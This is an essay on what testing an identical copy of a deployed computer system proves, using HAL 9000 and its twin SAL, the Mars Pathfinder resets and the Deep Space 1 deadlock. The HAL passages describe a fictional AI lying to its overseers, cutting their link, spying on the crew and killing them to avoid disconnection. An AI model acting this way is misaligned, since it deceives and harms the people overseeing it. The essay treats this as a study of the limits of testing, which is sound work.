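# Testing a deployed computer system on an identical copy: what a match proves and what it leaves open

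## What a twin test is and what it assumes

A twin test is a check that engineers run on a copy of a computer system to learn about the original. They do this when the original is out of reach, as a spacecraft is, or when an experiment on it could hurt people or interrupt its work. The copy, or twin, has the same program and nominally the same hardware. If it passes its tests, or gives the same answers as the original, the engineers count that as evidence about what the original will do. The strength of this evidence depends on what else the two machines had in common during the test.

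The best-known twin is a fictional one, in Stanley Kubrick and Arthur C. Clarke's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). A computer called HAL 9000, which runs a spaceship, predicts that the AE-35 unit, a part that keeps the main antenna pointed at Earth, will fail within 72 hours. An astronaut retrieves the part from outside the ship and finds nothing wrong with it. According to Shmoop's study guide to the film, Mission Control then tells the crew that HAL's prediction was wrong, based on results from its own twin 9000 computer. HAL blames the discrepancy on human error and repeats that the 9000 series has a perfect record.

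Both sides in this exchange argue from copies. Mission Control trusts a 9000 on the ground to judge the antenna as well as HAL can, so it counts a disagreement against HAL. HAL argues that he hasn't made a mistake because no other 9000 ever has.

The comparison worked as a check on the antenna prediction and gave the crew good reason to suspect HAL. Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a small space pod, where they think HAL can't hear them, and agree to disconnect him if he proves to be wrong. HAL reads their lips through the window, kills Poole with another pod, and cuts off life support to the three sleepers, none of which the twin's results had indicated.

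### What the twin did not share

In Clarke's sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), Heywood Floyd, the official who approved the plans for the voyage, explains in a memorandum what had gone wrong. Investigators had found an alien object on the Moon, and a presidential order kept it secret, so officials hid the real purpose of the mission from Bowman and Poole. They told HAL, because he had to be able to finish the mission alone if the crew died, and forbade him to reveal it. But his designers had built him to process information accurately, without distortion or concealment. According to Floyd, HAL could not satisfy both demands and developed something like a psychosis, directed at the people monitoring him from Earth. He tried to break the radio link with them, first with the false report about the antenna unit. Floyd admits that he is guessing how HAL went from there to killing the crew.

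So HAL's prediction was a lie, and the twin check couldn't distinguish a lie from a miscalculation, because either would have produced the same disagreement about the same part. In the novel version of *2001*, according to the University of Bergen database Machine Vision UiB, Mission Control traces the false predictions to a programming conflict and wants HAL disconnected to resolve it. HAL responds by breaking the connection. Mission Control had come close to the right diagnosis, but this didn't tell them how HAL would react to the plan to disconnect him.

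In the sequel, Clarke names HAL's twin as SAL 9000, at the University of Illinois in Urbana, and writes that SAL, too, could find nothing wrong with the antenna unit when she received the data. He does not say whether she had HAL's secret orders, either in the chapter that introduces her or in Floyd's memorandum, and Mission Control's message in the film concerns only the antenna. It is more likely that she did not have them, because the secrecy rules were strict and a laboratory machine had no mission to complete, but a careful team might equally have loaded them to keep the copy faithful.

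If the twin had agreed with HAL, Mission Control would have concluded that the part was about to fail. That conclusion might have been wrong, since identical copies can share a fault. Mission Control would also have learned nothing about what HAL would do under threat of disconnection, because nobody had tested either machine in that situation.

Clarke's sequel contains something close to the missing test. Dr Chandra, HAL's creator, tells SAL that he proposes to disconnect some of her circuits, including those for her higher functions, as a rehearsal for reviving HAL. He asks whether this disturbs her. She replies that she can't answer without more specific information, then asks about the risks and, finally, whether she will dream. Anyone who had used SAL's calm to predict HAL's behaviour would have been badly wrong. Chandra had told SAL what he was planning and why, and that he would reconnect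 her. HAL learned of the plan to disconnect him by spying on two men who were trying to hide it. He may also not have known, as SAL did, that disconnection is reversible. Dennett and Stork (2020), in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, raise the possibility that his trainers never properly explained this to him.

### Terms

The *deployed system* does the real work, and engineers want to know what choices it will make. A *twin* is a copy of it that they keep for testing, with the same program and nominally the same hardware. Two circuit boards with the same part number can still differ in age or temperature, or one may have a defective chip.

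The twin and the deployed system *match* when they give the same results on the same set of tests. A match is therefore always relative to a particular set, which could be ten easy tests or ten million hard ones.

Engineers usually run such tests under *standard conditions*, which are fixed inputs, settings and surroundings. If a result changes from one week to the next under these conditions, the engineer knows to look for the cause in the machine. The drawback is that conditions vary more in real use.

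*Stored state* is whatever a system carries over from its past, such as files, memory contents, counters and conversation history. In a small example from Clarke, SAL's accent has changed since she was first switched on because she has picked up Chandra's intonations over the years. HAL's stored state mattered much more. Chandra has reviewed the data from Discovery endlessly but still has only theories, because the facts he needs are in HAL's circuits near Jupiter. SAL herself advises that someone must go back to the ship.

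The *full situation* is everything that can affect a choice: program, settings, instructions, stored state, inputs, timing and surroundings. After Chandra revives HAL and erases his memories of the trouble, the captain of the rescue ship asks whether HAL can be trusted from now on. Floyd relies on the idea of the full situation, without using the term, when he promises her that the same set of circumstances can never arise again. She accepts his promise without much conviction.

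A twin in this sense is different from a *digital twin*, the engineering term for a computer model of a physical thing, such as a jet engine or a factory, usually kept up to date with sensor readings. A digital twin of a wind turbine might calculate the temperature of a bearing from equations for friction and airflow, whereas a twin of the turbine's controller runs the controller's own code. The model is wrong where its equations are wrong or leave something out, while the copy misleads when engineers place it in a different situation from the original. Many laboratories combine the two in a *testbed*, which runs the system's software on real or simulated hardware. A real controller connected to a simulated turbine is a twin inside a model, so its test results can contain both kinds of error.

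### The twin argument at its strongest

The argument behind a twin test is valid when stated carefully, but the everyday version, "it's the same machine, so it will do the same thing," is careless.

Suppose a system is deterministic, meaning that its full situation fixes what it does next. Let *s* be its stored state and *x* be everything else that affects it during one step, including inputs, instructions, settings, timing and surroundings. Two functions then describe the system completely. The first gives its choice, *c* = *f*(*s*, *x*), and the second gives the stored state it carries into the next step, *s*′ = *g*(*s*, *x*). A perfect twin has the same *f* and *g*.

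If both machines start in the same stored state and receive the same *x*, they make the same choice and finish the step in the same stored state. The same reasoning then applies to the next step. As long as both receive the same *x* at every step, the twin's choices match the deployed system's, however many steps they run. Some safety-critical computers rely on this. They run two processors in lockstep, on the same inputs at the same clock cycle, and treat any difference in output as a sign of a hardware fault.

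If the program uses a random-number generator that starts from a stored seed, the seed is part of *s*. If its randomness comes from physical noise, the same full situation fixes only the probability of each choice, so two perfect copies can differ on a single run.

Conversely, if two deterministic machines give different answers, they must differ in program, hardware, stored state or input. A single disagreement is enough to prove this. If HAL and his twin were deterministic, their disagreement was such a proof, and Mission Control could have asked what the difference was as well as which machine was right about the antenna. The secret orders are one possible difference. *2001 A Space Odyssey*, a screenplay draft from December 1965, contains another. Simonson, a computer expert at Mission Control, dates the trouble to a conversation about two months earlier, when Poole and Bowman questioned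 HAL about the purpose of the mission and he had to lie to them. A ground copy with the same program and the same orders would not have had that conversation.

Agreement proves much less, because two machines in very different conditions will often give the same answer to a routine question. HAL, for example, kept running the ship competently while the conflict in him grew.

No two machines share every detail of their situation, but twin tests are useful every day because most details make no difference. A thermostat's behaviour, for example, does not depend on the colour of the wall. The twin needs to share only the details that matter, and most of the real disagreement is about which ones those are. A match does not show which details matter. If stored state never varied in the tests, they contain no evidence about whether it matters. The engineer has to find out another way, for example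 by reading the program or by deliberately varying the stored state to see what happens.

A standard test typically leaves these things unmatched:

- **Instructions and settings.** Testers may not have the deployed system's current ones, or may not have permission to see them. HAL's orders were secret.
- **Stored state.** Testers like to start a twin fresh so that one test can't disturb the next. The deployed system keeps its past.
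- **Inputs, and the order in which they arrive.** A test set contains what its authors thought of. It would have taken an unusual tester to show the ground computer silent footage of two men discussing whether to switch it off.
- **Timing and load.** Two events can arrive in the opposite order, or arrive while the machine is busy with something else.
- **The individual hardware.** Age, radiation or a bad connection can affect one unit and spare its copy.
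- **Surroundings, including the effects of the system's own actions.** HAL controlled the pods, the doors and the hibernation equipment. A computer that is checking antenna data in Illinois can't lock anybody out.
- **The fact of being in a test.** If anything about a test is visible to the system, it is one more input that differs from real use.

### Same program, same results, same choices

People who rely on a twin often confuse three claims: that the twin and the deployed system run the same program, that they give the same results in tests, and, the claim that matters, that they will make the same choices in use.

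An engineer can easily check that two programs are the same by comparing the files byte by byte, or by comparing short fingerprints computed from them. Making the copy is easy too. Dennett and Stork expect that once developers had built one HAL, they could clone thousands as readily as compact discs. Yet identical programs can behave differently when their situations differ. Kubrick and Clarke seem to have considered an extreme case. The Register's *2001* (2018), an article about the film and its early drafts, describes a script with a second, benevolent HAL who is determined to thwart his evil twin.

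Test records can show that two machines gave the same results. They don't establish that the programs are the same, since a program that merely stored the right answer to every test question would also produce a perfect match. Nor do they show how either machine will perform outside the tests. Bowman makes this point in the 1965 draft, when HAL invites him to look at an error-free service record. Bowman answers that he knows all about the record, but it doesn't prove that HAL is right this time. Dennett and Stork give a more technical reason for the same caution. HAL is a heuristic program, one that handles problems too large to search completely by cutting the search short. Such a program must sometimes be open to error, however rarely, so a clean record can show that it is very reliable but not that it is infallible.

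The claim that the two machines will make the same choices in use is a prediction. An engineer can infer it from identical programs only if both machines will face situations that are the same in every respect that affects the choice. To infer it from a match, the engineer needs the tests to have covered the situations that will come up, or needs some independent reason to think that the untested ones make no difference. People usually leave these extra premises unstated, though they are the premises most likely to be false.

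### A worked example

A small water-pump controller might have 20 yes-or-no inputs, such as whether the tank is full or a valve is open, and 10 bits of stored state. The inputs can combine in 2^20 (1,048,576) ways, and the stored state can take 2^10 (1,024) values. Together they make 2^30 situations, about 1.07 billion.

An engineer takes a twin of this controller and tries every combination of inputs, starting it fresh for each test. At 1,000 tests a second this takes about 17 minutes. The twin does the right thing every time, and so does the deployed controller when the engineer runs the same tests on it before installation. The tests cover all possible inputs, but only from one stored state, so they cover 2^20 situations out of 2^30, or 1 in 1,024.

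Now suppose that the ten bits count the hours since someone last switched the controller on, and that the count stops at 1,023. Because of a mistake in the program, the controller closes a valve that it should open once the count reaches 1,000. The twin and the deployed system have the same program and matched on more than a million tests, but the count stood at zero throughout the 17 minutes of testing. In the field, on a controller that nobody switches off, it reaches 1,000 after just under six weeks.

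The engineer could test every situation on a machine this small. If the ten bits can be set directly, testing all 2^30 situations takes about twelve and a half days at the same speed. Each further bit doubles the work, so exhaustive testing soon becomes impractical. With 64 bits of stored state, which is eight bytes and far less than an ordinary text message takes up, there would be 2^84 situations, and testing a billion per second would take about 600 million years.

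Reading the program helps far more than extra speed. An engineer who sees that the count affects the choice only through a comparison with 1,000 needs to test each combination of inputs just twice, once with the count below 1,000 and once with it at 1,000 or more. These tests, about 2.1 million in total, take about 35 minutes and find the mistake. No number of matching results on a fresh twin would have revealed how the program uses its stored state.

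The figure of 1 in 1,024 is a share of the possible situations, not the chance that the controller will fail. Some combinations may never occur, because a tank can't be full and empty at once, and the rest occur at very different rates. If a waterworks switches its controller off for cleaning every month, the count never passes about 740 and the fault never appears. A waterworks that leaves the same controller running will have the fault every time the valve should open, from the sixth week on.

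## Mars Pathfinder, 1997: a workload the tests had not included

The Mars Pathfinder spacecraft landed on Mars on 4 July 1997 with a small rover, Sojourner, and a weather instrument. Within days the lander's computer began resetting itself. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which ran the mission, kept a replica of the spacecraft in its laboratory. Months of testing had not prevented the fault, but once engineers knew what to run, they reproduced it on the replica in less than a day.

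*What really happened on Mars?*, an email that the flight software team's leader, Reeves (1997), sent to colleagues that December, gives the fullest account. Each reset restarted all the hardware and software and cancelled the commands still waiting to run. Data already in memory survived, but the rest of the day's work had to wait until the next day. According to the rover log by Mishkin (1997), controllers kept Sojourner in a safe mode on the ninth Martian day while engineers looked into the problem. On 14 July, the Associated Press reported in *Pathfinder Computer Takes A Little Break*, the second reset in just over three days interrupted the transmission of a panorama. A JPL representative compared the problem to a personal computer having too many things to do at once. The fault was in how one task could end up waiting for another, though a heavy workload was also part of the cause.

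### The missed deadline

A single processor controlled the spacecraft. Its software divided the work into tasks, and the engineers gave each task a priority. The operating system, Wind River's VxWorks, always ran the highest-priority task that was ready, even if it had to interrupt a lower-priority one.

The resets involved three tasks. The *bus scheduler* planned the traffic on the bus, a data line connecting the computer to devices such as the radar altimeter and the weather instrument. Only one task, which belonged to the operating system, had higher priority. The *data distribution task*, which ranked third, passed on whatever came in over the bus. The *weather task* was near the bottom in priority.

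The bus hardware came from the design of another spacecraft, Cassini, and required the software to schedule its activity eight times a second. This gave a cycle of 0.125 seconds, which repeated constantly:

1. The bus carries the traffic that the scheduler set up in the previous cycle.
2. When the traffic ends, the distribution task wakes and hands out the new data.
3. Later in the cycle, the scheduler wakes and sets up the next round of traffic.

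Each of the two tasks checked that the other had finished. If the distribution task was still running when the scheduler started, the software treated this as a serious error and reset the computer.

Most tasks collected their data from an area of shared memory. The weather task was an exception, because it received its data as messages through a channel that VxWorks provided. VxWorks protected an internal list for these channels with a lock, which only one task could hold at a time. Both the weather task and the distribution task needed this lock briefly. On Mars, they needed it in an unlucky order:

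1. The weather task took the lock.
2. Before it could release the lock, several medium-priority tasks interrupted it.
3. The distribution task woke, tried to send new weather data, and had to wait for the lock.
4. The processor returned to the medium-priority tasks, since they outranked the weather task. The weather task could not run, so it could not release the lock.
5. The scheduler woke, found that the distribution task had not finished, and triggered the reset.

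This is *priority inversion*, in which an urgent task has to wait for less urgent ones that don't use the resource it needs. The standard remedy is *priority inheritance*. While the distribution task waits for the lock, the weather task takes on that task's high priority, runs ahead of the medium-priority tasks and releases the lock. In an email also titled *What really happened on Mars?*, Jones (1997) summarises a talk by Wind River's David Wilner and credits the remedy to a 1990 paper by Lui Sha, Ragunathan Rajkumar and John Lehoczky.

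The fault was a known type with a published fix. The Pathfinder team had turned on priority inheritance for several other locks, but VxWorks created this one internally with the option off to save time, and Reeves says the team missed it.

### Why testing missed it

The reset occurred only when the spacecraft was collecting weather data and the medium-priority tasks were heavily loaded. An example with invented numbers shows why the load mattered. Suppose the distribution task wakes 40 milliseconds into the cycle and the scheduler wakes at 100. The weather task has already been interrupted and needs 1 more millisecond to release the lock. The distribution task then needs 5 milliseconds to finish.

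If the medium-priority tasks have 30 milliseconds of work left, the weather task resumes at 70 milliseconds and releases the lock at 71. The distribution task finishes at 76, well before the deadline. If the medium-priority tasks have 70 milliseconds of work left, they are still running when the scheduler wakes at 100, and the computer resets. The inversion happens in both runs, but the results of the first don't show it. A twin could repeat the first run many times and pass every test, and nobody would notice the inversion without examining a record of when each task ran.

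Before launch, the team had tested data rates and science activities only up to what it called the "best case". A good radio link adds to the computer's workload because it lets scientists send more data and plan more observations. The actual data rates were higher than the engineers had anticipated, and the amount of science rose in proportion, creating what Reeves called the "better than we could have ever imagined" case, which the team had not tested.

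*NASA tackles Pathfinder software glitch* (McHale, 1997) gives a slightly different description of the gap from JPL's Lloyd Keith, who was responsible for the flight computer and its operating system. He said the engineers had tested all the tasks at high rates, but not all at once. The two descriptions are compatible, because a tester can run each task at a high rate in turn without ever producing the combined load that keeps the weather task waiting past the deadline. In the terms of the opening section, the twin had the right program, but the tests had not reproduced the inputs or timing that would occur on Mars.

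The engineers saw the problem before landing but could not reproduce it. Accounts differ on how they responded. According to Jones, Wilner told his audience that one or two resets had occurred in testing and that the engineers, in a kind of denial, had blamed a hardware glitch. Reeves insists that the team neither forgot the problem nor thought it unimportant, but was concentrating on the entry and landing software and ran out of time. Unlike Wilner, Reeves was there, but he was also defending his own team's decisions. He also admits that he misinformed Wilner before the talk because he had mislaid his notes and was relying on memory.

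His defence of the priorities is reasonable. The team had designed the spacecraft to recover from resets, and had tested it through several in a row during the descent to Mars. Fixing a fault that lost an afternoon of science could wait, whereas an error in the landing software could have ended the mission. But these are reasons to tolerate the fault, and they would apply equally if it had never appeared on the twin.

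### Reproducing the reset in the laboratory

After the resets on Mars, the engineers knew far more than they had before launch. They knew which activities the spacecraft had been carrying out. They also knew which check had failed, because the software had identified the distribution task's missed deadline. They ran the same activities repeatedly on the ground, and the reset occurred in less than 18 hours.

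At eight cycles a second, 18 hours is about 518,000 cycles. The twin could therefore run the right activities for a long time without failing, because the weather task also had to be holding the lock at a bad moment. Jones says the reset finally came early in the morning, when all but one of the engineers had gone home. If the engineers had run the activities once and stopped, they would probably have recorded a pass.

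The engineers could not have learned much from a second reset without a record of what led up to it. The flight software contained a trace facility that continuously recorded events such as interrupts and messages between tasks. David Cummings, a JPL software engineer, had built it to find a bug in an early version of VxWorks for this computer, and Lisa Stanley of Wind River had extended it to cover the mechanism that later failed. The scheduler's code already stopped the recording and released the data whenever this error occurred. The output was too large to send from Mars to Earth, but in the laboratory the engineers could read all of it, and Reeves says that the priority inversion was then obvious. He adds in a later article, *Priority Inversion*, that the 18 hours also included the diagnosis and the choice of a likely fix.

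The engineers never saw a trace from Mars, so they had to infer that the two failures had the same cause. The evidence was good, since the same check had failed during the same activities. The stopgaps also fit this explanation. Controllers began to schedule activities one after another, which would have reduced the load on the medium-priority tasks. *The Latest Weather Report from Mars* (1997), a page from the mission, reported that full-day weather sampling would be delayed until 19 July, after a software patch.

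### What "test what you fly" secures

JPL had left the trace facility in the flight software on purpose. Jones's email called it fortunate that the debugging features were still there, but Reeves corrected this and cited his team's rule, "test what you fly and fly what you test".

The first half of the rule requires engineers to test the actual flight program and hardware, or as close a copy as they can get, and the second half requires them not to change the system after testing it. Removing debugging code just before launch, because the spacecraft doesn't need it, produces a program that nobody has tested. It may also change how long each task takes, which matters when a fault depends on timing. Pathfinder's team left the code in, so they could investigate the resets on the twin without first changing its software.

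The rule ensures that the program and the hardware match (*f* and *g* in the earlier notation), but not the stored state, inputs, timing or surroundings. NASA engineers working on the Artemis Moon programme now have separate names for the two requirements. In *The Test Like You Fly and Test What You Fly Approach*, Gill, Gurecki and colleagues use "test what you fly" for testing equipment that closely matches what will fly, and "test like you fly" for the wider aim of reproducing the mission's conditions and operations as well. Pathfinder's team did well on the equipment, but its tests fell short on the workload.

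*The Test Like You Fly Process Guide* (White and Tilney, 2016), written for the US Air Force's space programmes, bases its method on investigations of failed missions. It distinguishes whether a system meets its requirements from whether it can carry out its mission. Several missions met every requirement on the ground but failed early in flight. A test might confirm that a spacecraft delivers an image as quickly as required, but with little else running. Under the guide's method, engineers therefore build tests from the mission's timeline, including which activities overlap.

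No team can follow this advice completely. Gill and colleagues propose that engineers document every gap between test and flight as an exception and assess its risk. This is useful for known gaps, such as the Earth's gravity. It would have helped Pathfinder only if someone had written down that the data rate might exceed the best case, and anyone who had thought of that could have tested for it.

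### Checking the fix

The repair was to switch on priority inheritance for the lock. Reeves lists four reasons for caution. The setting was global, so changing it would affect every lock of that kind created afterwards. Nobody yet knew how this would alter the rest of the system. Wind River had left the option off for speed, so the change might slow the computer down. The message mechanism might also behave differently.

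JPL asked Wind River to analyse the last two concerns. Wind River's engineers concluded that the loss of speed would be minimal, and that the mechanism would behave as before if only one task ever waited on each channel, which was the case on Pathfinder. JPL addressed the other two concerns through its own analysis and tests, then tested the whole system extensively before changing anything on Mars.

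Unlike the test results, Wind River's conclusion about the mechanism applied to any workload, including ones nobody had run, as long as its one condition held. JPL could check that condition against its software's design. An engineer who reads the pump controller's program has the same advantage over one who only runs it.

JPL then sent the spacecraft only the differences between the old and new software, and a program on board checked them and modified the spacecraft's copy. According to the introduction to *A Conversation with Glenn Reeves* (1999), an interview in Dr. Dobb's, the computer held two copies of its software, and the team always kept one original intact in case a patch went wrong. Jones reports no further resets after the change.

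### Diagnosis and prediction

The twin was much more useful for explaining the fault than for warning of it, because the two jobs need different evidence. To diagnose the resets, the engineers needed just one run that reproduced a failure they could already recognize. They knew roughly which conditions produced it, and they could keep trying. To rule out resets before launch, they would have needed to know that no run would fail under any workload the mission might bring. Each successful test ruled out only one possibility, and none of the tests included the workload that caused the resets.

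An identical copy may not help engineers diagnose a fault if they don't know what conditions triggered it. Cummings (2010), in *Haven't found that software glitch, Toyota?*, describes another Pathfinder bug, which the team found before launch. His colleague Steve Stolper had written a calculation that should always give an even number and added a check that it did. The check failed once in the laboratory. The engineers repeated the calculation many thousands of times, perhaps millions, and never saw it fail again.

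They found the cause by reasoning instead. Stolper's code was sound, so they guessed that a hardware signal had interrupted the calculation at the wrong microsecond and the operating system had lost a carried digit. When they reviewed the operating system's code with its developer, they found that bug. Cummings is certain that nobody on the team would have called the software bug-free before launch.

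NASA now tries to make ground tests better at prediction. Goddard Space Flight Center's *Rules for the Design, Development, Verification, and Operation of Flight Systems* (2025) recommend at least 72 hours of uninterrupted, error-free running for the two most important classes of mission, with realistic daily scenarios and stress conditions, because frequent restarts can hide faults that take time to develop. These include slow race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two events happens first. The rules also call for engineers to work out which deadlines can fall at the same moment, and to keep 30 per cent of average processor time unused when the spacecraft ships.

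JPL reproduced the reset in 18 hours, but it was running the activities that had already failed on Mars. At the best-case data rates used in the earlier tests, even a 72-hour run might well have finished without a reset.

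## Deep Space 1, 1999: a timing fault that thousands of ground runs missed

Before Mars Pathfinder landed, nobody had run its twin at the workload that later caused the resets. Remote Agent, a program that took control of NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft in 1999, was tested more thoroughly. Its engineers ran it about 3,000 times on the ground, and one rehearsal covered the complete two-day flight plan on a testbed with spare flight hardware. Within a day of taking control in space, part of it froze because of a timing fault that had never appeared in those runs.

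### Remote Agent

NASA launched the Deep Space 1 spacecraft in October 1998 to test 12 new technologies. Controllers normally send a spacecraft a timed list of commands. The Remote Agent software, which NASA's Ames Research Center developed with JPL, instead took goals, such as "thrust for at most 12 hours", and worked out the commands itself. When it took over on 17 May 1999, nearly 120 million kilometres from Earth, it became the first artificial intelligence software in primary command of a spacecraft, according to JPL's *Computer program assumes spacecraft command*.

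*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes Remote Agent's three parts. The *planner* turned goals into a schedule of activities. The *executive*, which contained the fault, carried out the schedule, breaking each activity into commands and running many tasks at once. *Livingstone*, the diagnostic part, compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to work out what had failed and how to work around it.

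NASA originally planned to make Remote Agent part of the spacecraft's main software. In March 1997 it reduced Remote Agent to an experiment of at most six days, and the project based its flight software on Pathfinder's. Remote Agent sent its commands through that software, and controllers could shut Remote Agent off with a single command. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues point out in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that, because Remote Agent was an experiment, it did not have to meet the testing standards for flight software.

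### The ground campaign

The most realistic testbeds were scarce. On one of them, the Hotbench, the team managed only ten tests in four weeks. The team therefore ran a wide range of scenarios on cheap, less realistic testbeds and kept the realistic ones for a few important cases.

| Testbed | Fidelity | Equipment | Formal tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unix workstations | Lowest | Simulators only | 269 tests of the planner, repeated for six software releases |
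| Babybed and Radbed | Low | The team's own simulators; Radbed had the flight type of processor | More than 300 tests of normal and faulty situations, repeated for six releases |
| Papabed | Medium | Flight type of processor, with the project's official simulators | Ten tests, including the likeliest and most serious faults |
| Hotbench and Deep Space 1 testbed | High | Flight type of computer, with spare flight hardware where feasible | Normal scenarios and safety checks: ten tests for each of two releases on the first, two tests on the second |

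These figures add up to about 3,400 tests, close to the 3,000 runs that Nicola Muscettola of Ames mentions in JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999). Nearly half of these tests exercised only the planner, so they could not have exposed a fault in the executive. Only 22 of the formal tests used the two high-fidelity testbeds, but these ran no faster than real time, and a single test could last many hours. Havelund and colleagues put the total testing time on JPL's flight system testbed at more than 300 hours.

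The campaign found many bugs, but published counts differ. Havelund and colleagues report 100 to 200 over 18 months, mostly from the low-fidelity testbeds. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, report more than 800 in six months. Bernard and colleagues count 580 problem reports over two years, including some requests or reminders. Part of the difference may come from bugs that developers fixed without filing a report.

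The team did its best testing on the planner. In March 1999 new restrictions from the Deep Space 1 project forced the team to replace a six-day scenario with a two-day one, too late to redo all the tests. After a failure, the planner might have to produce a new plan at any of the 172,800 seconds in those two days. The engineers studied the planner's model of the spacecraft and identified 25 times at which the structure of the plan would change. They ran 88 tests at, near or between those times and found two more bugs. Reading the pump controller's program would similarly help its tester choose what to test.

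Nobody did the same for the order in which the executive's tasks ran. Bernard and colleagues acknowledge that they focused their tests on the spacecraft models and exercised the underlying reasoning engines only as a side effect.

### Twenty hours in command

Telemetry confirmed at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May that Remote Agent was in control. The team had run the same planning problem on Papabed the day before, under conditions it believed were practically identical. Almost at once, the planner surprised the team by backtracking much more in flight than it had on Papabed, abandoning partial plans to try others. The engineers eventually traced the difference to a file listing the asteroids to photograph, which differed between Papabed and the spacecraft.

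The planner still produced a correct plan. Bernard and colleagues admit that the mismatch gave them the same kind of unease that critics feel about autonomous spacecraft. They argue that although this combination of pictures was new, the planner had handled each kind of step before, and that confidence in the components can justify confidence in the complex behaviour they produce. That is reasonable when the components don't interfere with one another, but the executive was about to fail because two of its tasks interfered with each other.

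Remote Agent handled a simulated camera fault, made a new plan, photographed asteroids and started the ion engine. At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, controllers realised that it had not switched the engine off when it should have. The spacecraft and most of Remote Agent were working normally, but the executive had stopped carrying out the plan. Remote Agent had met about 70 per cent of the experiment's objectives.

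The team used the executive's low-level commands to collect information, then halted the experiment. By late afternoon, the team had found the fault in the code. Ron Garret, who designed the executive's programming language, recalls in the CoRecursive podcast interview *LISP in Space* that the engineers retrieved a list of the spacecraft's processes and what each was waiting for, and that one was waiting for something that should already have happened.

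### How two tasks came to wait for each other

The fault was a race condition between two tasks. When their steps ran in the wrong order, the result was a *deadlock*, in which each task was waiting for a signal that only the other could send.

The executive's tasks used such signals, called events, to coordinate their work. An event wakes only the tasks already waiting for it, and a task that starts waiting afterwards misses it. The programmers therefore gave each event a counter that goes up by one at every signal. Before a task waits, it compares the counter with the value it last read. If the counter has changed, the event has been signalled since then, and the task carries on without waiting.

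This works unless the signal arrives after the check and before the wait. In the timeline below, the counter values are invented.

| Step | First task | Second task | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks the counter, finds the same value as before, and goes on to the instruction to wait | | 7 |
| 2 | Loses the processor before it starts waiting | Gets the processor | 7 |
| 3 | | Signals the event, but no task is waiting for it | 8 |
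| 4 | | Waits for a signal from the first task | 8 |
| 5 | Resumes and starts waiting, without checking again | Still waiting | 8 |

The first task will signal only after it wakes, and the second will wake only when it gets that signal. The first task would have seen the new value and carried on if the second had signalled before step 1, and it would have woken normally if the signal had come after step 5.

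The programmers had left out a *critical section*, a stretch of code during which the processor may not switch to a competing task. If the check and the wait had been inside one, no signal could have arrived between them.

### Same program, different timing

A test run does not normally control when the processor switches between tasks. Havelund and colleagues explain that the timing depends on the operating system, what else is running and other details of the environment, which is why the deadlock could occur in flight after thousands of ground runs without it.

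The testbeds differed from the spacecraft in several ways that could shift the timing. Some had faster processors. The team's own simulators reproduced little more than the flight software's messages and the delays before them, and could skip hours of idle time in a second. The team had also changed how Lisp, the language most of Remote Agent was written in, switched between tasks. Lisp had originally relied on frequent timer signals, which conflicted with the design of the flight software, so the engineers made them less frequent.

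Garret remembers the ground tests as running on a copy of the flight hardware, with only the space environment simulated. Most of the testbeds were less like the spacecraft than that, and even the best ones replaced some devices with simulators. The asteroid file was another difference. It changed how much work the planner had to do, but the team did not connect it with the deadlock.

Even a very good copy can repeat the same harmless timing indefinitely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 microseconds pass between the check and the wait, and that on a testbed the second task always signals about 3 milliseconds after the first has started waiting. A thousand runs would then all test the same safe order. If some other job on the spacecraft delays the first task by 3 milliseconds, the signal can arrive between the check and the wait on the first run. Three hundred hours without a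 failure are therefore some evidence of how often the deadlock occurs with the testbed's timing, but much weaker evidence of how often it occurs with the spacecraft's.

In the opening section's notation, *f* and *g* were the same, but the timing, which is part of *x*, differed. Pathfinder's fault also depended on timing, but it needed a heavy workload, which engineers could reproduce once they knew about it. The Deep Space 1 team had already rehearsed its full two-day scenario, but repeating the same activities did not guarantee that one task would interrupt the other at the same moment.

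### Why the patch stayed on the ground

The engineers quickly wrote a patch and designed a six-hour scenario to cover the remaining 30 per cent of the objectives. They tested the two together on Papabed overnight. On Wednesday the Deep Space 1 managers accepted the new scenario but refused the patch. They said the patch had not been tested enough, and ground experience suggested that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur in six hours.

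This followed a policy the Remote Agent team had adopted months earlier. From January 1999 a board of senior members had to approve every change to the code, and it rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. The board was willing to leave known bugs in place because there was no longer time to repeat the tests after each fix, so it was often safer to keep the old program and choose a scenario that avoided the bug.

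The argument about insufficient testing was sound, but the low estimate of the risk is harder to defend because it rested on ground runs in which Tuesday's failure had not appeared. In flight, Remote Agent had by then deadlocked once in about 20 hours. A second deadlock would have done little harm, though, because controllers could shut Remote Agent off and the engineers had tested a contingency procedure that would still have met most of the objectives. Pathfinder's controllers did send a patch, but their lander kept resetting and had much more work to do.

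The six-hour run took place on Friday without another deadlock. However, a message about the state of the ion engine got lost on its way to Remote Agent, which left it with incorrect information about the engine. The error was harmless, and the experiment met all its objectives. When Bernard and colleagues wrote their report the following year, they still did not know why the message had disappeared.

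### Searching every order of events

A *model checker* can find this kind of fault without waiting for an unlucky run, and researchers at Ames had already used one on another part of the executive. The tool explores every state that a model of a program can reach. Wherever more than one task could run next, it follows each possibility, so if a signal can arrive between the check and the wait, it will find that case, however rare it would be on a real processor. When it reaches a state that breaks a rule, it reports the sequence of steps that led there.

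Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such tasks can interleave in more than five trillion. A model checker can avoid trying every order because many orders lead to the same state. If a state recorded only how far each task had got, three tasks would have at most 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 states. Counters, locks and other variables multiply this number, and for a large program the total soon exceeds what a computer can store.

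In April and May 1997 the Ames group applied a model checker called SPIN to the code that stops tasks from working against each other, for instance when one needs a camera on and another needs it off. A task locks any condition it depends on. The researchers checked that every task released its locks before ending, and that if a locked condition failed, the tasks relying on it would stop. They found five errors. One only made some code run twice, and the other four arose when tasks interleaved in unexpected ways. Each search took 20 seconds or less and covered up to 200,000 states. The executive's programmers said that other methods would probably not have found these errors.

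In one of the errors, a monitoring task looked for failed conditions, found none, checked the event counters and went to sleep. If a condition failed between the last check and the sleep, the task missed it. The researchers recommended a critical section. The same mistake caused the 1999 deadlock, in code that the programmers wrote after the 1997 check ended.

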